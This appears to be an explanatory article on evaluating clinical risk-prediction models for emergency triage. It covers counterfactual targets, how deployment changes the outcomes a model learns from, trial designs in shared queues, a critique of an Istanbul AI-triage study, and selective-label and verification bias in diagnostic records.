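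Positivity means that some patients of each kind received each priority. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) makes this a condition for predicting risk without treatment, so at least some people in the data must have gone untreated. In the invented department, nobody with the sign waits once the model is running, so records from that period don't show what waiting would do to them. Older records give a risk of 30%, but nobody was overtaken then. To reach 36%, an analyst must assume that being overtaken raises risk by the same proportion for patients with the sign as for patients without it.

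Exchangeability and positivity are hard to satisfy together. If staff follow the score strictly, exchangeability holds because the log contains every reason for a patient's priority, but positivity fails because high-scoring patients never wait. If staff often overrule the score, some high-scoring patients do wait, but the log may not record why. Analysts can give extra weight to the few who waited. Alternatively, the hospital can care for a randomly chosen group without the score, which solves both problems.

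Consistency requires, among other things, that "wait" and "fast" have clear meanings. A wait might last twenty minutes or five hours, with hourly checks or none. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) points out that clinicians rarely make a treatment decision only once. They repeat, postpone and revisit it, so a useful definition of "wait" has to include what happens at the next review. In the queueing model from *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026), giving urgent patients faster access always slows access for the rest if patients keep the priority they arrived with. But if the service moves patients who get worse into the urgent group, stronger priority for that group can shorten waits for both groups, though the service is full more often and turns more new arrivals away. Waiting could therefore carry different risks in two hospitals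 that use the same model and the same two labels.

Analysts can partly check positivity by counting how many patients of each kind waited. They cannot check exchangeability from the data, because that would require knowing reasons for treatment that nobody recorded. The 2020 paper by van Geloven and colleagues notes that only the people who made the treatment decisions can confirm exchangeability. For triage, that means asking nurses why they moved patients up or down.

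Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by taking the effect of treatment from published trials and combining it with a risk model fitted to records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, used this method for the prevention of heart disease in 4 million British patients. They found that a simple version of the model counts a drug's benefit twice when it rescores a patient. If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, the model subtracts the drug's full effect at the next visit and also predicts a lower risk because the pressure has fallen. They solve this by continuing to use the pressure from before treatment. A triage model could make the same mistake if it rescored a patient whose oxygen level had risen only because a nurse had given her oxygen.

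The approach still needs a trial whose patients and treatment resemble the hospital's own. There are many trials of blood pressure drugs, but probably none of a particular department's fast track, and the fast track's effect would depend on how long that department's ordinary queue was.

### Would a counterfactual target make retraining unnecessary?

Mishler and Dalmasso argue that models which guide decisions should predict counterfactual outcomes, because those outcomes stay the same when the decisions change. For patients with similar characteristics, if p is the share who get a fast-track place, then in simplified form:

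observed risk = (1 − p) × P(Y(wait) = 1) + p × P(Y(fast) = 1)

Introducing a model changes p and therefore the observed risk, so developers who train on observed risk have to keep retraining to account for the model's own effects. The two potential risks on the right do not depend on p. A model that predicts P(Y(wait) = 1) should therefore remain correct however many patients staff fast-track, and under what the researchers call reasonable conditions, developers do not need to retrain it to account for its own influence.

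One of those conditions fails in a queue, where a person's outcome depends on other people's priority. When the invented department introduced its model, the risk that a patient with the sign would face if made to wait rose from 30% to 36%, still a much smaller change than the fall in observed risk from 30% to 5%. The ranking of the two groups stayed the same, because the risk of waiting rose by a fifth in both. The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, that a counterfactual target reduces the model's effect on its own target without removing it.

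The more serious difficulty is learning the target. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) prove in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that patients' characteristics and outcomes from a period with a model do not determine what the risk would have been without it, unless the analyst adds assumptions. They suggest also recording what staff would have done without the score. Before the score appears, a triage nurse could write down the priority she intends to give. If the score affects patients only through their priority, and the log contains the other reasons for that priority, analysts can then reconstruct the risk without the model. But they also need outcomes for patients who received the priority that the nurse intended. In the invented department, they would have no outcomes for patients with the sign who waited.

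A counterfactual target can also go out of date for ordinary reasons. Y(wait) depends on the care a patient gets while waiting. If the hospital starts hourly checks in the waiting room, or if waits double in winter, the risk of waiting changes and the old predictions are wrong. Mishler and Dalmasso exclude this by assuming that patients and their responses to each decision stay the same over time. "Risk if no model were in use" can also become outdated, because after ten years with a model, few of the nurses may have worked without one, and the care that the phrase describes may no longer exist anywhere.

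### Scores that do not guide treatment

Many hospital predictions do not decide who gets treated, and for those the observed risk may be what people need. A manager planning tonight's intensive care beds wants to know how many patients will deteriorate with the model running. In the invented department, 580 will, but a manager who used the risk without a model would prepare for 1,000. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) accept ordinary prediction models for planning care and offering psychological support. Balcarcel and colleagues likewise say that causal methods might not be necessary when a model only estimates the probability of an event.

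Ordinary models are also easier to build and check, because every prediction can eventually be compared with a recorded outcome. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, concludes that such models can be excellent at forecasting what happens under the care patients actually receive and can still fail to predict what would happen under different care. This failure can occur even if the hospital doesn't change the software. If a nurse sees the bed manager's forecast of 5% for a patient with the warning sign and decides that the patient can wait, the patient's risk becomes 36%.

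## Measuring whether the model changed outcomes

In the invented department, 1,000 patients deteriorate without the model and 580 with it. A real hospital sees only one of these totals and has to estimate the other from a different period, hospital or group of patients.

Boeken and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the deployment effect. They write D = 1 when staff see the model's predictions and D = 0 when they don't:

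τ(θ) = E[Y | do(D = 1), θ] − E[Y | do(D = 0)]

E is the average of the outcome Y, θ is the model's settings, and "do" means the hospital made a deliberate choice. In the invented department, τ is 5.8% − 10%, or −4.2 percentage points.

Measuring a model's accuracy doesn't show whether using it improves patients' outcomes. Researchers at seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system compared a model's forecasts of who would need admission with those of more than 500 emergency nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. This kind of comparison can show whose forecasts are better, but not whether patients would recover faster if staff acted on them. Ashour and colleagues tried to estimate the benefit of greater accuracy. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000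 emergency visits, and 45 to 120 more false alarms, but they describe this as exploratory modelling under assumed thresholds and rates of illness.

### Before and after a launch

The simplest design compares outcomes before and after the hospital starts using the model. It works better if the hospital first runs the model silently, scoring live patients but hiding the scores from staff. Because staff can't react to hidden scores, analysts learn how patients with each score fare under ordinary care. In the invented department, the share of high-scoring patients who deteriorate would fall from 30% in the silent period to 5% after launch, while the share of low-scoring patients who deteriorate would rise from 5% to 6%. Without the silent scores, analysts might see only the overall fall from 10% to 5.8% and miss the harm to low-scoring patients.

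But the two periods may differ in other ways. Taylor and colleagues used a before-and-after design to study the American triage tool in *NEJM AI*, and Levin and colleagues reused the data for their economic analysis. The three departments launched the tool on different dates between May 2021 and April 2023, when many hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic. Visits rose by 9.6% after launch. Levin and colleagues attribute the rise to the capacity that faster care created, but patients may instead have been returning to hospital after the pandemic. If many of the extra patients had minor problems, that could also help explain why nurses put more people in the least urgent levels and why the median stay fell. The researchers adjusted the fall in length of stay for other differences between the periods, but they could adjust only for differences that had been measured.

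The economic analysis excludes patients who left before staff decided whether to admit or discharge them. The published totals imply that they made up about 2.3% of visits before launch and 2.2% after, so excluding them is unlikely to explain the shorter stays.

A staggered launch lets analysts separate the model's effect from changes over time. Suppose two departments like the invented one spend the winter without a model, and 10% of patients deteriorate in each. By spring, milder illness has cut everyone's risk by a tenth. The rate falls to 5.2% in the department that has launched the model and to 9% in the one still waiting for it. A before-and-after comparison in the first department shows a fall of 4.8 points. Subtracting the one-point fall in the second department leaves 3.8 points, which is the model's true effect in spring.

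The subtraction is valid only if both departments would have followed the same trend without the model. Randomizing the order of launch, as in a stepped-wedge trial, makes this assumption safer. Levin and colleagues describe a staggered launch, but they compare each department with its own past. The different launch dates still make it less likely that a single event, such as one wave of COVID-19, caused the change in all three departments.

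### Patients on either side of a threshold

Many alerts appear only when a score passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60, a patient who scores 59 is nearly the same as one who scores 61, but only the second sets off the alert. A sudden jump in outcomes at 60 is therefore probably due to the alert. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design, and a hospital can use it without withholding the model from anyone.

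Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated a commercial score, the Epic Deterioration Index, on four general medical wards of one academic hospital. An alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. For patients with scores at the alert threshold, this reduced the risk of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the benefit could plausibly be anywhere from very small to large. Hakimzada, who reviewed the study for *The Hospitalist*, adds that deaths did not fall and that the study did not test the model separately from the review it triggered.

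The effect of a model can be very different from the effect of the care attached to it. If the invented department had filled its 2,000 fast-track places at random, about 993 patients would have deteriorated, compared with 1,000 with no fast track. Nearly all of the benefit in that example comes from choosing the right patients. On the wards that Gallo and colleagues studied, however, the joint review might have helped just as much if nurses had picked the patients themselves.

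A threshold design also measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit less than those far above it. In a queue, it can also overstate the benefit of using the model, because fast-tracked patients overtake those just below the threshold. Suppose patients near the threshold have a 10% risk when no model is in use, 1.7% on the fast track and 12% when overtaken. The jump at the threshold would be 10.3 points, but the fast track lowers their risk by only 8.3 points compared with using no model.

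If developers adjust the model or its threshold in response to earlier patients' results, those results affect who gets treated later, and the standard analysis does not account for this. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose rescoring each patient with the model versions and thresholds used for other patients. Analysts then compare treated and untreated patients whose full sets of scores are similar, and average the differences around the score of interest.

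Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested this on simulated patients in a heart disease prevention programme that had room for 30% of them. The referral threshold started at a 10% predicted risk. After the first 400 patients, it was adjusted every 100 patients to keep referrals near the target, and it settled at about 18%. At that final threshold, the method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure in the simulation was 24.7. A hospital could use the method only if it had kept every old version of its model. The method also would not correct the bias from a shared queue, because earlier patients can affect later patients' scores but each patient's outcome must depend only on their own treatment.

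### Randomising patients in a shared queue

Randomisation is the usual remedy when groups of patients may differ. Suppose the invented department keeps its model running but hides the scores of a few patients chosen by lot. These are held-out patients, whose outcomes could also help train a later model. A fifth of them have the warning sign. They wait while others overtake them, and their risk is 36%. The rest have a risk of 6%. The average is

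0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 6% = 12%

Among patients with visible scores, 5.8% deteriorate, compared with 12% of unscored patients, so the model seems to prevent 6.2 deteriorations per 100 patients. The true figure is 4.2, because 10% would deteriorate in a department without the model. The comparison overstates the benefit because the model makes the queue worse for unscored patients. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, because chance differences between the groups did not cause it.

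| Who is randomised | Deteriorate without the score | Deteriorate with the score | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few patients go unscored | 12% | 5.8% | 6.2 points |
| Half of patients go unscored | 11% | 5.4% | 5.6 points |
| Only a few patients are scored | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| Whole departments | 10% | 5.8% | 4.2 points |

The second row assumes that halving the number of fast-track patients halves the increase in other people's risk, from a fifth to a tenth. In the third row, so few people have priority that they delay hardly anyone, so the trial misses the harm that a full launch would do to patients without the sign. No split of patients within the queue gives 4.2 points.

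Patients lose 6.2 points, on average, if the department leaves them unscored while the model sorts everyone else. A hospital could use this figure to decide whether to exempt someone from the model, but it would mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

In the Swedish trial *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's risk score helped dispatchers send the first free ambulance to the patients at highest risk when there weren't enough ambulances for everyone waiting. They randomised adults with low-priority calls at two sites to be prioritised with the score or by current practice. If patients from both groups were waiting for the same ambulance, sending it to one would delay the other. Randomising each shortage instead of each patient, so that everyone waiting is prioritised by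 the same method, would remove most of this interference. Trials are rare in this field. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* found five studies of tools that support dispatch decisions, of which one was a randomised trial.

### Randomising whole departments

If researchers randomly choose which departments get the model, patients triaged with it no longer compete for places with patients triaged without it. The trial then correctly compares 5.8% with 10%. It must be much larger, though, because patients in one department share staff, habits and a neighbourhood, and so provide less information than the same number of patients from many departments.

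Statisticians estimate this loss with the formula 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients in each department and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between departments. If the ICC is 0.01 and each department has 10,000 patients, the formula gives about 101, so each department provides as much information as 10,000 / 101, or about 99, unrelated patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5.8%, researchers would need about seven departments with the model and seven without. For a fall from 10% to 9%, they would need about 137 of each.

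Randomising wards within a hospital is cheaper, but the wards may share doctors and intensive care beds, which brings back some of the interference. Even separate emergency departments can affect each other if ambulances divert from a crowded one to its neighbour. A single hospital could randomly choose the weeks in which it uses the model. It would then have to account for patients still waiting at the changeover, and for nurses who continue to look for signs they learned from the model during weeks when it is off.

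### Testing with random predictions

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a test for a narrower question, whether predictions affect outcomes at all. They study outcome performativity, the form of performative prediction in which a prediction about a person changes that person's own outcome. Comparing people who received high and low predictions from a real model would not settle the matter, because a good model gives high predictions to people who already differ from the rest. Their method, intervention testing, breaks that link by making the predictions random:

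1. For each person, toss a fair coin and issue a prediction of 1 or 0 accordingly, whatever the person's characteristics.
2. Let whoever normally uses the predictions act on them, and record each outcome.
3. Count how many people in each of the two groups had the outcome.
4. Compare the counts with a chi-squared test. If a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, conclude that predictions affect outcomes.

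No trained model is necessary, so developers could run the test while they are still collecting data. The paper also gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group, where a and b are the outcome rates after the two predictions:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

In the invented department, a few patients would be given random scores, and 1.7% of those with high scores and 12% of those with low scores would deteriorate. For these rates, the formula gives 46 people per group. For rates of 10% and 9%, it gives about 6,600. Both figures are too low for planning a trial, because the formula finds the group size at which an average result just reaches significance. About half of real results fall below the average, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many people.

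Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too weak to detect with the number of people available. They mapped these regions in three sets of simulations. In the simplest, the outcome depended only on the prediction. The second started from real data on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer and loans, and predictions nudged people towards one outcome or the other. Detection was harder there when one outcome was much more common than the other. In the third, only wrong predictions changed the outcome, and the test generally needed fewer people.

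They found no existing dataset made for studying such effects, so for a real example they used data from a Japanese online clothing shop that had placed some recommendations on its page at random. They treated left or right placement as the prediction, though a position on a web page is not really a prediction, and a click as the outcome. Placement had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so slight that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, the test gave a positive result in at most 4.2% of samples, which the researchers take as evidence of few false alarms. That reasoning is a little circular, since they relied on the same test to conclude that placement had no effect in the women's section.

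Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared their test with an older method by Adam and colleagues, which tracks changes in a deployed model's ability to catch true cases. The new test detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the data. But they had to rebuild the older method from a written description that left out how the model was updated, so the comparison may not be quite fair to it.

The main objection to giving triage patients random scores is ethical. Of 46 patients with a random low score, about nine would have the warning sign. Three of them would deteriorate, whereas fewer than one would if all nine had gone on the fast track. The test can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others, because it compares only the two groups' averages. Even a clear positive result would not show that the model benefits patients. In the invented department, the 10.3-point gap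 between patients given random high and low scores is the effect of priority on individuals, and it would exist even if the model ranked patients badly.

### Estimating the effect without a trial

Boeken and colleagues offer a method for hospitals that cannot randomise. They treat the hospital with the model and the hospital without it as two "domains", and look for information that carries over from one to the other. This information, which they call a domain pivot, is a set of variables that, once known, makes the outcome independent of whether the hospital uses the model. In triage, the pivot might be a patient's characteristics, the priority they received and the staff's reasons for it.

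Before launch, a hospital could show the model's score to one nurse, who writes down the priority she would give, while a second nurse who hasn't seen the score sets the patient's actual priority. Analysts then use the existing records to fit a second model that predicts risk from each patient's characteristics and actual priority. They apply this risk model to the priorities the first nurse wrote down and average the predicted risks to estimate the outcome rate after launch. The same procedure can estimate a "retraining effect", the change in outcomes from replacing one version of a model with another.

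In their artificial example, about half of people have a bad outcome without the system, and about one in 33 do with it. The method estimated the deployment effect at −0.47, which is consistent with that fall. For a second version, naively retrained on data collected while the first was in use, it predicted a rise of 0.47, enough to cancel the whole benefit. A hospital with that estimate could reject the second version before it harmed any patients.

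The calculation requires records of similar patients given each priority, and it ignores any effect of one patient's prediction on another patient's outcome. Both conditions cause problems in the invented department. Suppose it had tried the fast track on a few patients before launch. The method would then predict a 5% risk for patients with the sign, who would get a place, and 5% for everyone else, since nobody had yet overtaken them, giving an estimated benefit of 5 points. If analysts instead worked backwards from records made after launch, which included a few patients with the sign who had waited, they would estimate a 12% rate without a model and a benefit of 6.2 points. Randomising patients within the queue produces the same two errors.

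### An 18,000-patient comparison in Istanbul

The largest reported effect of AI triage on deaths comes from a single busy public hospital. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) describes 18,000 adults who came to the hospital's emergency department over 23 days in late 2024. A computer allocated 6,000 of them to each of three triage methods. For one group, nurses used Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that calculates urgency from patients' answers about their symptoms. For the other two, they used established written scales, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System.

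| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Classed as "poor" risk | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

That effect is not plausible. With 6,000 patients in each group, a confidence interval of that width implies very roughly 150 deaths with Infermedica and 375 with the Manchester scale, or 2.5% and 6% of patients. Usually, well under 1% of emergency department patients die, even counting the most critical. Boğa also excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for life-saving treatment. If the difference were real, seeing a doctor 20 minutes sooner would have prevented the death of about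 one in 27 of these fairly stable patients.

The groups also look too different to have been properly randomised. The "poor" category was based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, and the standard was supposed to be the same for all three methods, yet the category included twice as many Manchester patients as Infermedica patients. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between groups of 6,000. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, which would partly explain their higher death rate, or the triage method influenced the classification, which would make the category a poor basis for adjusting the results.

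Other figures are hard to reconcile. Reviewers looked for triage errors in 300 charts per group, but the reported rate for Infermedica, 0.93%, is not a whole number of patients out of 300, and the paper lists 57 errors among 6,000. Surveyed patients in the Infermedica group all rated their care at least 8 out of 10, while those in the Manchester group all rated it 8 or lower. The ethics committee approved the study seven months after data collection ended, on the basis that patients had received only standard care, but the hospital's standard was a three-colour scale that none of the groups used. Boğa calls the study randomised in some places and observational in others, and concedes that the study cannot firmly establish cause and effect. All three groups also shared one department's doctors, so even with perfect randomisation, shorter waits in one group could have meant longer waits in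 the others.

Boğa did not examine how triage affected the data for training later models. This matters less for Infermedica than for many tools, because its scores draw on a curated medical knowledge base and not only on a hospital's past outcomes. It matters more for the American tool, whose site-specific algorithms predict outcomes that triage levels may influence. Levin and colleagues report no results showing what a model retrained on the new records would learn.

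## Handling patients whose outcome was never established

A hospital often finds out whether a patient deteriorated, but for many illnesses it learns the diagnosis only if someone orders a test. A triage model influences who gets tested, because patients with low scores tend to see a doctor later and have fewer tests. If one of them has an illness that nobody looks for, their record often looks the same as a healthy person's.

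Patients whose outcome was never established are an instance of the selective labels problem. An undiagnosed illness is still there and may still harm the patient, unlike a masked deterioration, which never happened. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) also lists examples from outside medicine, including hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

### How missing tests distort the record

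Suppose 5,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain, and 500 of them have a blocked heart artery. Doctors test the 1,000 who look worst and find 250 blockages. The other 250 are among the 4,000 people who go home without a test.

| How an analyst treats the untested patients | Estimated rate of blockage |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Counts them as healthy | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |
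| Knows the truth about them | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |

Developers often choose the second option, usually because a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small group whom doctors already suspect of being ill (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, 2022). In sepsis research, this choice can go unnoticed because many definitions of sepsis require a laboratory result, so a patient without one cannot count as having it.

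The records also make the doctors look more accurate than they were. All 250 known blockages were in patients the doctors chose to test, so they seem to have missed none, although they missed half. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients selected by an earlier test or judgment, and analysts then use those patients to measure the accuracy of that test or judgment. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, cite medical papers on the subject from 1978 and 1983, long before machine-learning researchers coined the term "selective labels". Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated five ways in which patients might come to have labels, and warn that a model's accuracy among labelled patients can be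 a poor guide to its accuracy among everyone it will score.

Now suppose the hospital introduces a triage model and halves its testing. The 500 tests find 150 blockages, so the recorded rate drops from 5% to 3%, even though there is as much disease as before. The number of missed blockages rises from 250 to 350. The share of tests that find a blockage rises from 25% to 30%, so the hospital wastes fewer tests, but a manager could easily mistake the lower recorded rate for a sign that patients are healthier.

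### Unequal testing between groups

Suppose the 5,000 patients come in equal numbers from two neighbourhoods, each with 250 blockages. Doctors test 600 people from the first neighbourhood and find 150 blockages, and test 400 from the second and find 100. If developers count untested patients as healthy, the recorded rates are 6% and 4%, and a model that can tell the neighbourhoods apart will rank people from the second too low. If doctors follow the model, they will test even fewer people from the second neighbourhood, a feedback loop that Chang, Sjoding and Wiens describe.

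Chang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of inequality in testing. "Disparate censorship" means that doctors test one group more often than another, which may be reasonable if that group is sicker. "Undertesting" means that doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Even undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than for the other. Chang and colleagues prove that the gap in ranking accuracy disappears if the groups have the same characteristics and the same relationship between characteristics and disease, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart, although it may still underestimate everyone's risk.

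The researchers simulated patients with ten characteristics to see what happens when the groups differ, and made doctors require a higher risk before testing one group. When that group had more disease, the gap in AUC between the groups grew as testing became stricter. When it had less disease, the gap never exceeded 0.01, since there were fewer cases to miss. Gaps also appeared when the signs of disease differed between groups but doctors looked for the same signs in both. The researchers give heart attacks as a real example, since women's symptoms may differ from men's.

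They then looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from one American hospital, comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were less likely to have blood counts, basic blood chemistry, blood cultures, chest X-rays, blood gas tests and a test for heart failure. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove undertesting, because they did not establish that the two groups were equally likely to be ill. Even so, developers who use the database and count untested patients as healthy will have labels of different quality for the two groups.

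### What the records show without assumptions

An analyst who assumes nothing about the 4,000 untested patients can give only a range for the overall rate of blockages. If none of them has a blockage, the rate is 250 out of 5,000, or 5%. If all of them do, it is 4,250 out of 5,000, or 85%. Statisticians call these figures bounds. Elmer and colleagues used the same reasoning to get their range of 26% to 86% for potential recovery after cardiac arrest.

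After the hospital halves its testing, the bounds widen to 3% and 93%. The recorded rate could therefore have dropped whether disease became less common, stayed the same or became much more common. Selectively labelled data also do not determine a model's average error without further assumptions, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes.

We can narrow the range with the modest assumption that doctors choose whom to test at least as well as chance would. Blockages are then no more common among untested patients than among tested ones, so at most 25% of the 4,000 have one, and the overall rate lies between 5% and 25%. This range is still too wide for setting a triage threshold, but it rules out most of the original one. The assumption could fail if patients mostly got tests by asking for them and the sickest people were the least likely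 to ask.

### Modelling who gets tested

An analyst can get a single figure by using tested patients to represent untested patients with similar records. One way is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble those doctors rarely test. Another is to fit a model that predicts disease to the tested patients and apply it to the untested ones.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) combine a model of testing with a model of outcomes to estimate how a model will perform at a hospital that has not used it yet. They have labels for some patients at the old hospital and none at the new one. In standard settings, estimates from such combined methods approach the right answer as the data grow if at least one of the testing and outcome models is correct. In experiments with eICU, a database of intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the evaluated model's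 true error than those of methods that corrected only for selective testing or only for the change of hospital.

The method requires exchangeability and positivity, here for testing instead of treatment. Exchangeability means that the records include every reason for a test that also bears on the patient's risk, and positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of a test. Applying the method to the new hospital also requires that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals, and that the new hospital not have many patients of a kind that the old one almost never saw. Ulichney and Coston point out that analysts cannot use the data to check whether these risks are the same, just as they cannot check exchangeability.

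The chest pain example violates the conditions however the hospital keeps its records. If the records omit "looks bad", tested and untested patients seem alike, so the analyst applies the 25% rate to everyone and estimates 1,250 blockages instead of 500. If the records capture perfectly how each patient looked, the analyst can see that doctors tested nobody who looked well, so there are no test results from which to estimate that group's rate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) similarly argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records omit nothing relevant.

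De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. If every doctor would send a certain kind of patient home without a test, developers could add such patients to the training data as healthy. This is sensible for a healthy teenager with a pulled chest muscle. It is riskier where doctors all tend to make the same mistake, because developers would take their agreement as evidence that the patients were healthy, and the model would learn the mistake.

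Developers can also fill in each missing label with a model's own estimate, known as a pseudo-label. *Characterizing Fairness* describes two versions of this. In "reject inference", which deals with loan applicants a bank turned down, the model's estimates replace only the unknown outcomes. In the other version, they also replace the known outcomes, so everyone has an estimated risk instead of a yes or no. Chang and Wiens use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing labels and refitting the model to those estimates. Refitting cannot reveal what the doctors saw but did not write down, so the accuracy of pseudo-labels depends on the assumptions behind them.

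### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

In bail cases, courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release. Bail researchers developed a method for this problem that does not require knowing why each decision was made. Some judges release more people than others, so if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, the lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kind of people strict judges jail.

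*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a procedure called contraction. The analyst starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released, then counts those with the highest risk scores from the model as jailed, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The outcomes of everyone still counted as released are known, so the analyst can compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's without guessing any missing labels.

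In a hospital, the doctor who tests the most patients corresponds to the lenient judge. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 similar patients with chest pain, and 100 in each group have a blockage. Dr Adams tests 400 and finds 80 blockages. Dr Brown tests 200 and finds 50. The analyst ranks Dr Adams's 400 tested patients by the model's score and keeps the top 200, of whom 65 have a blockage. Testing the patients the model ranked highest would therefore have found 15 more blockages than Dr Brown found with the same number of tests.

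The 65 blockages are what the hospital would find if the model chose among patients whom Dr Adams would test anyway. A model choosing freely from all 1,000 patients might pick some of the 600 she did not test, and nobody knows their diagnoses. Contraction also cannot evaluate a policy of testing more than 40% of patients. It relies heavily on one doctor's patients, so the estimate may be imprecise, and it is biased if she works the night shift and sees sicker people. A successful triage model would gradually make contraction harder to use, because doctors who all follow the same score test the same patients.

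*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known application. It uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges as one of several ways to handle missing outcomes. In a policy simulation, releasing defendants according to a model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that a policy could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

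These gains are simulated, and "up to" means the figures are maximums. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that a judge may care about more than the outcome a model predicts, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequality. Likewise, a doctor who does not test a frail patient may have judged the risk correctly and decided that the test would do more harm than good.

### Using later events as a substitute label

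A hospital that never tested a patient may still learn whether she had a heart attack or died in the following month. Analysts can use such events in place of the missing diagnosis.

Suppose 40% of people with an untreated blockage have a serious heart event within 30 days, compared with 2% of people without one. Among the 4,000 untested patients, 100 of the 250 with blockages have an event, and so do 75 of the 3,750 without. An analyst who treated all 175 events as missed blockages would get the number wrong and would mislabel many individual patients. If she knew both rates, she could work backwards to the correct total:

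(175 − 2% × 4,000) ÷ (40% − 2%) = 250

But her estimate depends heavily on the rates. If she assumed 1% of people without a blockage had an event, she would estimate 346 missed blockages, and at 3% she would estimate 149. She would also underestimate the total if some patients had heart attacks at another hospital that did not share its records.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used later events in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of heart attack testing in emergency care. They modeled each patient's risk and examined cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from it. Doctors tested many patients who were at predictably low risk and gained nothing from the test. They also left many patients at predictably high risk untested, and some of these patients later had serious heart problems or died. The doctors might have had good reasons that were not in the records, so the researchers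 also compared shifts whose staff happened to test more or fewer people. This comparison, which resembles the one between lenient and strict judges, supported the same conclusion.

### When the model cannot see part of the disease

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer identified a way that selective testing can reverse a model's ranking. Their study concerns models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the syndrome produce a distinctive ECG, but others can occur with a normal one, especially unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but blood tests show no lasting damage. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, which involves threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for patients they already suspect have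 the syndrome.

When doctors catheterise a patient with a normal ECG, they must have some other reason, such as alarming symptoms or a worrying blood test, so the patient is quite likely to have a form of the disease that the ECG does not show. A model trained only on the ECGs of catheterised patients can therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of danger. Among patients whom doctors did not catheterise, a normal ECG usually means that the patient does not have the disease.

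Schubert and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. Call a case "hidden" if the ECG does not show it. For patients with a given ECG, let a be the chance that doctors test someone with hidden disease, and b the chance that they test someone without it. Then

odds of hidden disease among tested patients = odds among all patients × a ÷ b

For untested patients, the last part becomes (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b). In the simulation that the researchers built, with testing at its most selective and 70% of cases hidden, a is 81.5% and b is 13.5% for the most normal ECGs, so testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease by about six. For the most abnormal ECGs, doctors test 90% of patients either way and the odds do not change. Their formulas then give these rates of disease, visible and hidden together:

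| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

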